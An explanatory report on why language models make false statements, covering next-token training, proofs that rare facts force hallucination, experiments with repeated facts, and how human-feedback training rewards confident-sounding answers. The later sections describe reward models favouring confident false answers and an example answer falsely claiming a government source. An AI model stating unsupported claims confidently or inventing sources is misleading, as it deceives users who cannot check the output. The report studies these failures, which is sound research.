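# Factual accuracy in language models: why training does not guarantee it, and who checks the output

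## What a language model is trained to do, and what checking a fact requires

A language model is a computer program that takes some text and computes how likely each possible continuation is. It can write an essay or answer a question by adding one likely piece of text after another. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, and many people now use them to look things up. Much of what the chatbots write is true, but the false statements are in the same fluent, confident prose, so a reader cannot pick them out by tone. Researchers who study factual accuracy ask why these errors happen, how often, and who should catch them.

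### Predicting the next token

Models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of DEEPSEEK, which can reach a model as the four tokens D, EEP, SEE and K. This can affect how well a model counts letters. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in the word, which has one. A related model that first spelled the word out letter by letter got it right.

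*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) defines a language model as a probability distribution over sequences of tokens. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. A developer can therefore train a model by next-token prediction, which means showing it real text and adjusting it to give high probability to each token that actually comes next. *RLP* (2025), a paper on pretraining methods, traces the idea to Claude Shannon's 1951 work and describes it as still the standard objective.

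Suppose that Mia Holdner, a person Kalai and colleagues invented for an illustration, is real, and that one obituary in the training text contains the sentence "Mia Holdner's birthday is April 1". The model receives the words up to "is" and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Early in training, it might give each month the same probability, so "April" gets 1/12. After "April", the token "1" gets 1/30. The loss on the date is the sum of the negative logarithms of these probabilities, about 2.5 + 3.4 = 5.9. The training algorithm then slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to lower the loss. If the two probabilities later rise to 1/2 each, the loss on the date drops to 1.4.

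Averaged over all the training text, this quantity is the cross-entropy loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\hat p) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\left[-\log \hat p(x)\right]$$

Here $p$ is the distribution the training text comes from, $x$ is a piece of text drawn from $p$, and $\hat p(x)$ is the probability the model gives to $x$.

The formula refers only to the text, not to Mia Holdner herself. If the obituary had misprinted the date as April 7, training would have pushed the model towards April 7, with the same fall in loss. Now suppose that three pages out of four give April 1 and the fourth gives April 7, and treat the date as a single choice. The average loss is lowest, at about 0.56, when the model's probabilities match the proportions in the text, with 0.75 on the right date and 0.25 on the wrong one. A model that was more accurate than the text, with 0.99 on the right date and 0.01 on the misprint, would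 have a loss of about 1.16, roughly twice as high.

A model that matches its training text often states the truth, because most pages that mention a famous fact state it correctly. Kalai and colleagues note that large models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong. For facts about little-known people such as Mia Holdner, Kalai and Vempala proved a lower bound on how often a well-fitted model will be wrong, even when its training text contains no errors.

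Part of the difficulty is that developers train the model to predict text and then use it to write. Kalai and Vempala illustrate the difference with a sentence saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday because of the good reviews. The same probabilities that help a phone keyboard suggest "sandwich" after "tuna" will produce mostly falsehoods when a program uses them to write such sentences unprompted, with names and days filled in. In Kalai and colleagues' analysis, the errors come from fitting the distribution of language, whatever order the words are produced in. They reject word-by-word generation as the explanation because human speakers also produce one word at a time.

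### What each stage of training adds

Training on a huge body of text in this way is called pretraining, and it produces a base model. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually full account of the process, because the team, led from the Allen Institute for AI, released all its data and code along with the models. The team pretrained the models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, mostly from web pages and academic PDFs, then trained them on another 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering. The larger of the two base models took about 47 days to train on a cluster of up to 1,024 processors, and the remaining work on it took about nine days.

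A base model continues text. Given a question, it may well continue with a second question, as an exam paper would. Post-training, which covers all the later stages, turns it into a model that answers. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model trains on example answers. The objective hardly changes. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) explains that the model still learns to give high probability to the tokens in its training text, but that text is now a response to an instruction. The model learns to reproduce the wording of the response, so if the writer got a date wrong, it learns the wrong date. The writer may also be another model. The Olmo team's examples include synthetic ones with long stretches of written-out reasoning.

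Human feedback supplies a different signal. People compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. The developer fits a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices, then uses reinforcement learning to adjust the language model towards answers the reward model scores highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It is still in use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists "preference selection" among the tasks of workers the company engages through outside platforms. The raters convey a preference. A rater who looks up Mia Holdner's birthday can prefer the right date, but one who doesn't can judge only by how the answer looks.

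Only the last stage of training rewards correctness directly. A program compares a mathematical result with an answer key, or runs a piece of code against tests, and the model gets its reward if the result passes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and gives mathematics and code as its typical uses, fields where answers are easy to check automatically. Most statements about the world have no answer key, and somebody would have to build one to grade an answer about an obscure birthday this way.

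Reinforcement learning is also limited in how much it can improve factual accuracy. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to post-training, explains that it only strengthens attempts the model already makes. Test scores from the Olmo project are consistent with this. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1 Think scored 96.2, compared with 49.2 for the previous generation's model of the same size. On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, many of them about little-known subjects, the score fell from 37.2 to 30.9. The two models differ in many ways besides their reinforcement learning, so the comparison does not isolate its effect, but it shows that a model can become far better at mathematics without becoming any better at recalling facts.

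Not every model goes through all four stages. According to *What Broke & Why*, developers building models for reasoning or multi-step computer tasks often skip the preference stage and go straight from example answers to automatic grading.

### What it takes to check a statement

Verification means comparing a statement with evidence that is independent of the model's output. Asking the same model again does not provide that evidence. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for the birthday of Adam Kalai, their paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. The disagreement showed that at least two answers were wrong. Three identical answers would still have needed checking against an independent source, such as a birth certificate, because they would all have come from the same model.

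A proper check needs a definite claim, a source, a judgement of whether the source supports the claim, and someone answerable for the result.

A paragraph written by a model can be partly true, so it has to be split into definite claims before it can be checked. Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025), in *HALoGEN*, built programs that break an answer into small units, such as the name of each software package that a piece of code imports or the title of each paper in a list of references. The split has to preserve hedges. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, point out that "X is likely true" and "X is true" are different claims, which a checker should not merge.

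A fact has to be checked against a source other than the model. The HALoGEN programs looked up package names in the Python Package Index and paper titles in the Semantic Scholar database. When sources disagree, someone has to decide which one to follow. Liu and colleagues call this decision the "conflict policy" and make it an explicit part of any test. Ravichander and colleagues chose a single source of truth for each task and conceded that a different source could produce different verdicts.

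The checker then judges the claim true, false or unknown. Finding a source is not enough, because a cited reference can exist without supporting the claim. HALoGEN left that failure for later work to measure. Judges also make mistakes. For some tasks, HALoGEN used a language model as the judge and compared its verdicts with the researchers' own on 100 items per task. The two agreed on 91% of items for summaries and 92% for simplified texts. Agreement was 83% on whether an answer had accepted that two historical figures met when their lives never overlapped.

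Someone has to take responsibility for the result, given those error rates and the choice of source behind every verdict. A program can do the other three steps but not this one, because it cannot pay a refund or lose a licence.

In plain generation, the model computes probabilities for the next token, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats until the answer is complete. The process never isolates a claim, opens a source or compares the two. If the chatbot gives Mia Holdner's birthday correctly, it does so because the obituary was correct and training fitted the model to it closely enough.

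Developers can add some of the missing steps. A search tool provides a source by fetching documents and adding them to the model's input before it answers. The judgement still happens within ordinary token generation, and it can fail. Liu and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which someone asks for the capital of Freedonia, the system retrieves a page explaining that Freedonia is a fictional country from a Marx Brothers film, and the model names a capital anyway.

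Training a model to abstain, that is, to decline or say "I don't know", keeps some doubtful claims from reaching the reader without checking them against a source. How readily a model abstains depends on how its developer trained it. Anthropic ran Claude Mythos 5.1 on AA-Omniscience, a test covering 41 topics. The model has no web access during the test, and a grader marks each response as correct, incorrect or an abstention. Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than the earlier Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones.

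### Hallucinations, unfaithful answers and copied errors

The meaning of "hallucination" has changed over time. According to Liu and colleagues, machine translation researchers first used the word for output unrelated to the source sentence. Summarisation researchers then applied it to anything in a summary that the document did not support, even if it was true. When general chatbots arrived, it came to mean fluent statements that are false about the world. These meanings can conflict. Suppose a passage says that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, and a model, asked where Holmes lives, replies that he is fictional and has no real address. The reply is true but contradicts the passage.

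A hallucination, as this report uses the word, is a plausible false statement that a model presents as fact. Liu and colleagues give the example of a claim that Haruki Murakami won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, which went to Jon Fosse. An answer is unfaithful if a document supplied to the model does not support it. Their example is a summary stating that a company beat analysts' expectations when, according to the article, it had missed them. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, calls these "factuality" and "faithfulness" hallucinations, but using a separate word for each is less confusing. A checker needs only the article to catch the unfaithful summary, but has to consult the prize records to catch the false Nobel claim.

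A model can reproduce its training text accurately and still make a false statement because the text was wrong, as with the misprinted obituary. The statement still counts as a hallucination because it is false and sounds like fact. Ravichander and colleagues also class it as one, but give it its own category because the cause is different. When they traced errors back to the training text, they often found the made-up software packages there, word for word. For wrong claims about where US senators went to college, the correct information was often in the text. Cleaning the data might help prevent made-up packages, but it would do little to prevent the wrong claims about senators.

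### Developer, deployer and user

Most people use language models through another company's product. For example, an airline might buy access to a model from the company that trained it, use the model to answer questions in its website's chat window, and give it a copy of the baggage rules. A passenger then asks whether a second bag costs extra. The company that trained the model is the developer, which EU law calls the "provider". The airline is the deployer, the organisation that uses the model in its own service. The passenger is the user, who reads the answer and acts on it. One company can be both developer and deployer, as OpenAI is when it offers its own models through ChatGPT, and a user can also be a doctor or a lawyer at work.

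Suppose the chatbot tells the passenger that her second bag is free, but the airline charges her for it at the airport. Air Canada ended up before a tribunal over a wrong answer from its website's chatbot. The airline's rules may have stated the fee, in which case the chatbot's answer was unfaithful to them. Or the airline may have given the chatbot last year's rules, which it repeated correctly. The passenger can't tell from the answer which of these happened.

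The developer, the airline and the passenger have unequal means of checking the chatbot's claim. The developer can train the model to stick to documents and to decline to answer, but it has probably never seen this airline's baggage rules. The airline wrote the rules and knows when they changed, but it did not train the model and may know little about how often the model's answers depart from a document. The passenger has a specific claim to check, but her only source is the airline. She could find the baggage page and read it herself, but she was hoping the chatbot would save her that work.

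## Why predicting text leads to false statements

Language models repeat some errors from their training text, but a base model trained on flawless text would make false statements too. Kalai and colleagues proved this by comparing two tasks, writing valid text and judging whether a given text is valid. A well-fitted model that does badly at judging must also do badly at writing. If nothing in the training text distinguishes Mia Holdner's birthday from any other date, the model will write false birthdays for her.

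### Using a language model as a judge

The proof starts with a set of plausible texts, which excludes gibberish. The valid texts, including "I don't know", form the set $\mathcal{V}$, and the texts with at least one error form the set $\mathcal{E}$. The training text comes from a distribution $p$ that never produces an error. The trained base model is a second distribution, $\hat p$. Its error rate, err, is the probability that a text drawn from $\hat p$ is in $\mathcal{E}$.

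Kalai and colleagues call the judging task Is-It-Valid (IIV). A classifier receives a text and has to label it "+" or "−". Half of the examples come from $p$ and have the label "+". The other half are errors picked uniformly at random from $\mathcal{E}$ and have the label "−".

A language model can do this without further training, because it already gives every text a probability. The rule is to answer "+" if $\hat p(x)$ is greater than $1/|\mathcal{E}|$ and "−" otherwise, where $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of possible errors. The share of examples that the rule gets wrong is $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$. Kalai and colleagues proved that for any base model

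$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\cdot\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} \;-\; \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} \;-\; \delta$$

The fraction $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors. It is small for birthdays, since each person's birthday has one correct date and 364 incorrect ones. It is about 1 for yes-or-no questions, which makes the bound useless. Kalai and colleagues prove a separate theorem for multiple choice.

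Let $\mathcal{A}$ be the set of texts to which the model gives a probability above the threshold $1/|\mathcal{E}|$. The last term, $\delta = |\hat p(\mathcal{A}) - p(\mathcal{A})|$, is the gap between how often the model writes a text from $\mathcal{A}$ and how often the training distribution produces one.

The proof counts the classifier's mistakes on each side of the threshold. Above it, the mistakes are errors labeled "+". Each error makes up $1/(2|\mathcal{E}|)$ of the IIV examples, and the model writes it with a probability of more than $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, over twice that share. Below the threshold, the mistakes are valid texts labeled "−". Twice their share of the examples equals the probability that $p$ produces a text below the threshold, and the model's probability of doing so is the same to within $\delta$. There are only $|\mathcal{V}|$ valid texts, and each one below the threshold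 has a probability of at most $1/|\mathcal{E}|$ under the model, so valid texts take up at most $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ of the model's probability there and errors take up the rest.

Suppose the training data doesn't include the obituary with Mia Holdner's birthday, and the model gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. The threshold is 1/364, which is slightly higher, so the rule labels every date "−". It mislabels only the true date, which makes up half of the examples, so $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is 1/2. No date is above the threshold, so $\delta$ is 0. The bound is 1 − 1/364, or 99.725%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.726%.

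Suppose the model puts all its probability on 14 July, which is wrong. Its error rate is 100%, but $\delta$ is 1, so the bound drops to zero. The theorem is informative only about models with a small $\delta$.

### Why training makes δ small

Pretraining tends to produce such models, because a large $\delta$ means that the cross-entropy loss could easily be lower. Imagine multiplying the probability of every text above the threshold by a number $s$, then rescaling so that all the probabilities again add up to 1. Kalai and colleagues show that $\delta$ is the size of the slope of the loss as $s$ moves away from 1:

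$$\delta = \left|\frac{d}{ds}\,\mathcal{L}(\hat p_s)\right|_{s=1}$$

For example, the model might put 60% of its probability above the threshold when 70% of the training text lies there. Then $\delta$ is 0.1, and raising $s$ lowers the loss until $s$ reaches about 1.56, where the two percentages match. Once the loss is at a minimum, changing $s$ can't lower it further. The argument assumes that the model is flexible enough to make this adjustment and has been trained enough to reach it.

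A small $\delta$ is a weak form of calibration that requires little knowledge. The model that gave all 365 dates the same probability had a $\delta$ of zero. A weather forecaster who gives the long-run average chance of rain every day is calibrated in the same weak sense. Base models often meet stricter standards of calibration too, as OpenAI's plots for GPT-4 before reinforcement learning show.

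The theorem concerns how a model fits the distribution of text. Its proof uses only the probability of a complete text and does not rely on predicting one word at a time, so the theorem would apply equally to a system that produced a whole paragraph at once.

### Facts that appear only once

Judging whether a statement is valid is easy for some subjects. A model can learn spelling patterns from enough correctly spelled text and so reject "Greatings". But seeing a thousand other people's birthdays doesn't help it judge a statement about Mia Holdner's, because birthdays follow no pattern.

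Kalai and colleagues represent such cases with a simplified world of arbitrary facts. Each question has one correct answer, chosen at random from a set of possible answers and independently of the other questions. The training text gives either the correct answer or "I don't know", and each answer can be worded in only one way. Some questions, such as the date of Einstein's birthday, come up much more often than others.

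A singleton is a question that the training data answer exactly once. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of singletons divided by $N$, the number of training examples. In this world, whatever the training method, the following holds with a probability of at least 99%:

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{sr} - \delta - \frac{2}{m} - r_N, \qquad \text{where } r_N = \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}}$$

Here $m$ is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, which is 364 for birthdays. The 2 above it is the number of valid responses, the right date and "I don't know". The term $r_N$ allows for chance variation in the training sample and shrinks as the sample grows.

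Singletons set the error rate, even though a model could memorise them, because their share of the training data indicates how much is missing from it. This method of estimating what is missing goes back to Alan Turing, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. Suppose a birdwatcher logs 100 birds, and 12 of them are the only one of their species in the log. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next bird will be of a new species is 12/100. Likewise, if 20% of the training examples are singletons, then about 20% of new examples from the same source will answer questions whose answers are not in the training data. The model's output on those questions cannot depend on the right answer. The proof therefore treats the answer as if it were picked at random after training, so a model that names a day of the year will be right one time in 365.

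*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), which presents a later version of the theory, contrasts birthdays with the capitals of countries. Training text mentions most capitals many times, so their singleton rate is near zero, and models rarely get them wrong.

Kalai and colleagues give a rule of thumb: if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a base model should hallucinate on at least 20% of them. The full formula gives somewhat less, and much less when the training set is small. They also construct a calibrated model that memorises every answer in the training data and otherwise picks a date at random. An upper bound on its error rate shows how close the lower bound comes to the best that calibration allows. With a singleton rate of 20%, 364 wrong dates per person and a $\delta$ of zero, the two bounds are:

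| Training examples | Lower bound for any model | Upper bound for the constructed model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 7.7% | 21.2% |
| 100 million | 18.0% | 20.1% |
| 1 billion | 18.9% | 20.0% |

Any miscalibration is also subtracted from the lower bound. At a million examples, the term for wrong dates lowers the bound by only half a percentage point, while the term for sample size lowers it by almost 12 points. Below about 330,000 examples, the bound is negative and therefore uninformative.

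The drop in the lower bound does not mean a small training set is safer, because much of it comes from rounding in the proof. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* derives tighter inequalities before replacing them with the simpler formula. For a million examples, the tighter inequalities give a lower bound of about 15.5%.

Adding "I don't know" to the training text does not get rid of these errors. The constructed model outputs "I don't know" as often as the phrase appears in the training text. When it does give a date, it may have no basis for that date.

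### Other causes of error

Singletons, facts that appear only once in the training data, don't explain every kind of hallucination. Authors publicise their books and articles, so a reference often appears on personal web pages, in CVs and in announcements of talks. Few references should therefore be singletons, yet models are known for inventing them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores this kind of fact less reliably than a database built from the same training text.

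A model can also be unable to represent a pattern. Trigram models, dominant in the 1980s and 1990s, predict each word from the two words before it. Kalai and colleagues consider the prompts "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", with "her mind" and "his mind" as the possible endings. Both prompts end in "out of", so a trigram model gives each ending the same probability after either prompt. If the prompts are equally common, the model will be wrong half the time, however much text it trains on.

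This follows from their theorem for multiple choice, which does not need calibration:

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\left(1 - \frac{1}{C}\right)\cdot\text{opt}$$

$C$ is the number of choices, and opt is the lowest IIV error a model of the given type can reach. With two choices and an opt of 1/2, the minimum error rate is 1/2. Kalai and colleagues classify the miscounted Ds in DEEPSEEK as the same kind of error, because tokens are a bad representation for counting letters.

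Some questions have answers that no efficient program can find. For example, a model asked to decrypt a securely encrypted message cannot tell the right decryption from the wrong ones. Its IIV error is therefore high, and the first theorem applies even though the question has a definite answer.

Unfamiliar prompts also cause errors. Kalai and colleagues give the example of "What's heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead?", which may be rare in training text and may lead some models to a wrong answer. Real training text also contains errors, like the misprinted obituary. The theorems don't cover these errors, and Kalai and colleagues expect them to raise error rates. Post-training removes some of the errors that models copy from training text, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

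### Experiments with repeated facts

The theory's central prediction is that rare facts lead to hallucinations. This is hard to test on a commercial model because outsiders rarely have the training data, so Miao and Kearns (2025) built their own data in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*. They used Kalai and Vempala's original bound, which does not include prompts or abstentions. Under this bound, the hallucination rate is at least the share of facts that appear once in the training data (which Miao and Kearns call the monofact rate), minus the model's miscalibration and some small corrections.

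Miao and Kearns began with bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it. The facts were film records from the database IMDb, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. They varied how often each record appeared, trained a model on 10,000 samples, had it generate 10,000 records, and counted those that matched no true record. As the monofact rate went from 0 to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0 to about 50%. This is consistent with the bound, even though the hallucination rate rose only about half as fast as the monofact rate, because miscalibration rose too.

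The formula also suggests that deliberately miscalibrating a model might reduce hallucination, because miscalibration lowers the minimum hallucination rate. Miao and Kearns tested this by counting some training records twice. Doing so for 312 records, about 6% of the data, halved the hallucination rate in some cases. Doubling all the records had no effect because it left their proportions unchanged.

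Miao and Kearns repeated the experiment on four small language models from the T5 and GPT-2 families, all with fewer than a billion parameters. The training text consisted of invented biographies, with details such as a birth date, a college and an employer. Fewer monofacts again meant fewer hallucinations. For the smallest model, T5-Small, they took a dataset with a monofact rate of about 28% and repeated 5% of the examples ten times in the last stage of training. The hallucination rate fell by roughly 40%. Accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same, while a model trained without the repeats kept improving slowly.

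The 40% figure probably won't carry over to chatbots. In the two GPT-2 models, which share their basic design with most chatbots, the same late repetition increased hallucination. Repetition at the start of training reduced it by 8–10%, and repetition at both the start and the end had little or no effect. The theory does not predict these differences because it gives only a lower bound on the hallucination rate, and a model can stay well above that bound.

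Miao and Kearns think that repetition makes the model overconfident about the repeated facts, so it states them more often and makes doubtful claims less often. If so, part of the improvement comes from the model saying fewer different things. They warn that a model may keep stating the facts its developer chose to repeat. Their method also conflicts with the common practice of removing duplicates from training data to help models generalise.

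### What a model risks by saying something new

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, asked whether a model could avoid hallucination completely by giving up calibration. They found that in Kalai and Vempala's framework it almost certainly cannot, unless its innovation rate is zero. They define this rate as the probability the model gives to statements that are not in its training data. The framework treats all the training data as true, so any hallucination must be a new statement. They had to prove the converse, that a model that produces new statements will almost certainly produce false ones.

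The proof needs two assumptions. First, there are at most $K$ true statements, where $K is much smaller than the number of unseen statements, $|U|$. Second, given the training data, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. A model that produces any unseen statements then hallucinates with a probability of at least $1 - K/|U|$. If the model spreads its probability over many unseen statements, most of them are false. If it concentrates on one, that statement is probably false too, because the model has no basis for choosing it.

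Das and Srivastava also bound the rate. For any probability of failure $\eta$ between $K/|U|$ and 1, the following holds with a probability of at least $1-\eta$:

$$\text{hallucination rate} \;\ge\; \text{innovation rate}\cdot\left(1 - \frac{K}{\eta\,|U|}\right)$$

If $K/|U|$ is one in a thousand and $\eta$ is 5%, at least 98% of the model's new output is false. Das and Srivastava's bound does not depend on the size of the training set. Under the same two assumptions, Kalai and Vempala's bound weakened as the training set grew, so enough data might still have ended hallucination. They needed a third assumption to rule this out.

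The result depends mostly on the second assumption, which is often wrong outside arbitrary facts. A model that has learned to add can give the correct answer to a sum that its training text never contained. A familiar fact in fresh wording also counts as new, because the framework treats statements as strings of words and doesn't represent their meaning. Das and Srivastava can relax the assumption so that some unseen statements are more likely than others by a limited factor, but this weakens the bound.

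Das and Srivastava trained simple word-sequence models on 2,350 short customer reviews. They compared the share of generated sentences that were new with the share that were not plausible reviews, according to their own labels and those of four language models. The two shares rose and fell together. However, a sentence can read like a review and be false, so the result is weak evidence about factual errors. They also note that feedback on whether statements are true might reduce hallucination without reducing innovation.

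### Is hallucination inevitable?

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) argues that language models cannot avoid hallucinating. It uses a formal setting in which both the model and the correct answers are computable functions, meaning that a program could calculate them. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (Imamura, 2026) distinguishes this claim from a simpler argument that goes back to Alonzo Church and Turing in the 1930s. The simpler argument is that no program can determine whether every computer program will eventually stop, so a system that has to answer yes or no to every such question will get some of them wrong.

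Imamura then allows the system to abstain. A system that always abstains is never wrong, so what matters is how many questions a system can answer without error. For a consistent mathematical theory to which Gödel's incompleteness theorem applies, no program can answer yes to every statement the theory proves and no to every statement it disproves, even if it may abstain on all the others. To avoid errors, the program has to leave unanswered some statements that the theory proves or disproves. This limit does not apply to simpler theories, such as arithmetic with addition alone.

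These results concern the worst case, and Imamura points out that they are not estimates of how often real models hallucinate. They do not apply to birthdays, because the list of everyone's birthday is finite and a program could in principle store it and get every one right. Even for problems where some errors are unavoidable, those errors might be very rare, as Suzuki, He and colleagues argued in a 2025 paper, *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*.

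Other research examines a trade-off between validity and breadth. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) considered a learner that sees valid examples from an unknown language and gets no feedback on its mistakes. In general, the learner cannot identify the language. Das and Srivastava explain that Kleinberg and Mullainathan nonetheless proved that it can eventually generate new strings that all belong to the language. This result is compatible with the theorem about innovation because their assumptions differ. The theorem assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, which rules out the kind of structure that lets a learner go beyond its examples of a language.

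According to Kalai and colleagues, Kleinberg and Mullainathan's work and a 2025 paper by Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas together show that, for many classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid output or fail to produce the full range of valid output. A chatbot that repeated a few safe sentences would avoid invalid output, but it would leave out most valid output and be of little use.

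Kalai and colleagues reject the general claim that hallucinations are inevitable, using a simple counterexample. A program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers could give the chemical symbol for gold, work out 3 + 8, and reply "I don't know" to everything else, so it would never hallucinate. This is consistent with their theorem, because the program does not match the distribution of ordinary text and so has a large $\delta$. In OpenAI's summary of the paper, they state that hallucinations are not inevitable "because language models can abstain when uncertain". They accept that accuracy will never reach 100%, since some real-world questions are unanswerable.

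The counterexample is valid, but its program abstains correctly because someone decided in advance which questions it could answer. A chatbot that writes biographies on request has no list of answerable questions, so it would have the harder task of distinguishing dates it has good grounds for from those that merely fit the sentence. The theorems do not rule out a model that can do this. But they show that, for arbitrary facts, fitting the training text will not produce one, so any improvement has to come from post-training or from tools such as search.

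## What training on human feedback rewards

Post-training can correct a base model's errors only if some part of it depends on whether the answers are true. In RLHF, that part is the human comparison of answers. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic ran RLHF on its early chat models, including how much checking the raters did.

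### From choices to a reward

Anthropic collected about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons by having crowdworkers converse with a model and pick the more helpful and honest of two answers at each turn. It told the workers that "lying isn't helpful", but it did not expect them to do much fact-checking. They often preferred answers containing web addresses that did not work, though they could have checked these by clicking them. Anthropic chose which workers to keep mainly by how sophisticated and varied their conversations were, and did not measure how good their choices were. When its researchers later compared their own choices with the workers', the two groups agreed about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

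The reward model turns these choices into numbers. It gives each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$, and the developer fits the scores so that the difference between two of them predicts which answer a rater will pick. The usual formula is the Bradley–Terry model, from 1952:

$$P(y \succ y') = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\left(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\right)}}$$

The left side is the probability that a rater prefers $y$ to $y'$. Equal scores predict an even split, a lead of 1 predicts that 73% of raters will choose the higher-scoring answer, and a lead of 2 predicts 88%. As in pretraining, the loss is the negative logarithm of a probability, but here it is the probability given to the rater's choice rather than to the next token.

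Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to raise these scores. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the objective as

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] \;-\; \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}\right)$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the model it started from, which has usually been through supervised fine-tuning already. The KL (Kullback–Leibler divergence) term measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from their starting point and penalizes that movement. A larger $\beta$ makes the penalty weaker. The ideal solution multiplies the starting probability of each answer by $e^{\beta r(x,y)}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1.

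Neither formula has a term for truth, so a true answer gets a higher score only if raters tend to choose true answers. They can do this when they know the fact, notice a mistake or look something up. If raters do show this tendency, the reward model can extend it to facts no rater saw, because it starts out as a language model that has learned many facts from its training text.

### A rater who cannot see the error

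Suppose someone asks for Mia Holdner's birthday, which is April 1. One answer is "Mia Holdner was born on July 14." The other is "It may be April 1, but I'm not certain." A hundred raters compare the answers without looking up the date, and 70 choose the first because it is clear and direct. The Bradley–Terry formula then scores the false answer higher by ln(70/30), or about 0.85.

If the starting model gives the false answer 20% of the time and the hedged one 80%, training multiplies the odds of the false answer by $(70/30)^\beta$. The false answer's share rises to 37% with a $\beta$ of 1 and to 76% with a $\beta$ of 3, and the average reward rises with it.

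The same raters would have liked the first answer just as much if it had plainly given the right date. All 365 dates earn the same score when stated plainly, so the reward pushes the model towards naming a date but doesn't affect which one it names. The reward model has learned to score plain statements above hedged ones, and it can do this for answers about people the raters never asked about.

Suppose that half of the raters find the obituary and choose the hedged answer, while the other half choose as before. The false answer then wins 35% of the comparisons, and with a $\beta$ of 3, training cuts its share from 20% to 4%. In this example, training starts to favor the hedged answer once about 29% of the raters check, so a developer would not need every rater to look everything up.

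Bai and colleagues tested their reward model on pairs of answers for which they had already decided which was better. The model agreed with them on 86% of the pairs. In the three pairs it got most confidently wrong, it preferred a polished but misleading answer to one that admitted ignorance. The worst error was on a question about how US presidential elections work. The answer the researchers had labelled better apologised for not knowing and suggested a Google search. The other claimed to have found its information on a government website, then stated that there are 270 electors and that a candidate needs at least 250 of their votes. There are actually 538 electors, and a candidate needs 270 votes.

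The case is less damning than it looks because Anthropic's researchers wrote the misleading answer themselves, while the reward model had been trained only on answers written by models, so the text differed from its training data. "I don't know" is also a poor answer to a question that any encyclopedia covers. An accurate explanation might have scored higher than both answers, but the comparison did not include one.

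### Does the reward favour stated confidence?

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, compared copies of the same answer that differed only in stated confidence. They took answers from RewardBench, a test set for reward models, and added a confidence score on a scale of 0 to 10, using a random number from 7 to 10 for some copies and from 0 to 3 for others. The reward models consistently scored the confident copy higher, even when the test set marked the answer as worse. When the worse answer had the high number and the better answer had the low one, the reward models gave the worse answer the higher score much more often than they had without the numbers.

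Few chatbot answers end with a line like that, so the experiment shows a bias but not how much it affects ordinary prose. Leng and colleagues also asked models to rate their confidence on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions. The models trained on feedback mostly gave ratings near the top of the scale, while the versions from before that training gave a wider range of ratings.

High confidence is a fault only if accuracy does not rise with it, and Leng and colleagues' results on this are mixed. They trained Llama3-8B with standard RLHF and tested it on six datasets with two styles of prompt. Accuracy rose in ten of the twelve comparisons, and the gap between stated confidence and accuracy narrowed in nine, although they describe calibration as getting worse. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, interpret the wider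 literature as showing that post-training harms calibration even when accuracy improves.

Leng and colleagues reduced the bias by training the reward model further, on pairs that rank high confidence above low confidence after a preferred answer and below it after a rejected one. This improved calibration with little or no loss of accuracy. But the labels still come from raters' preferences, so if the raters preferred July 14, the corrected reward model would learn to reward high confidence in that date.

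### Agreeing with the user

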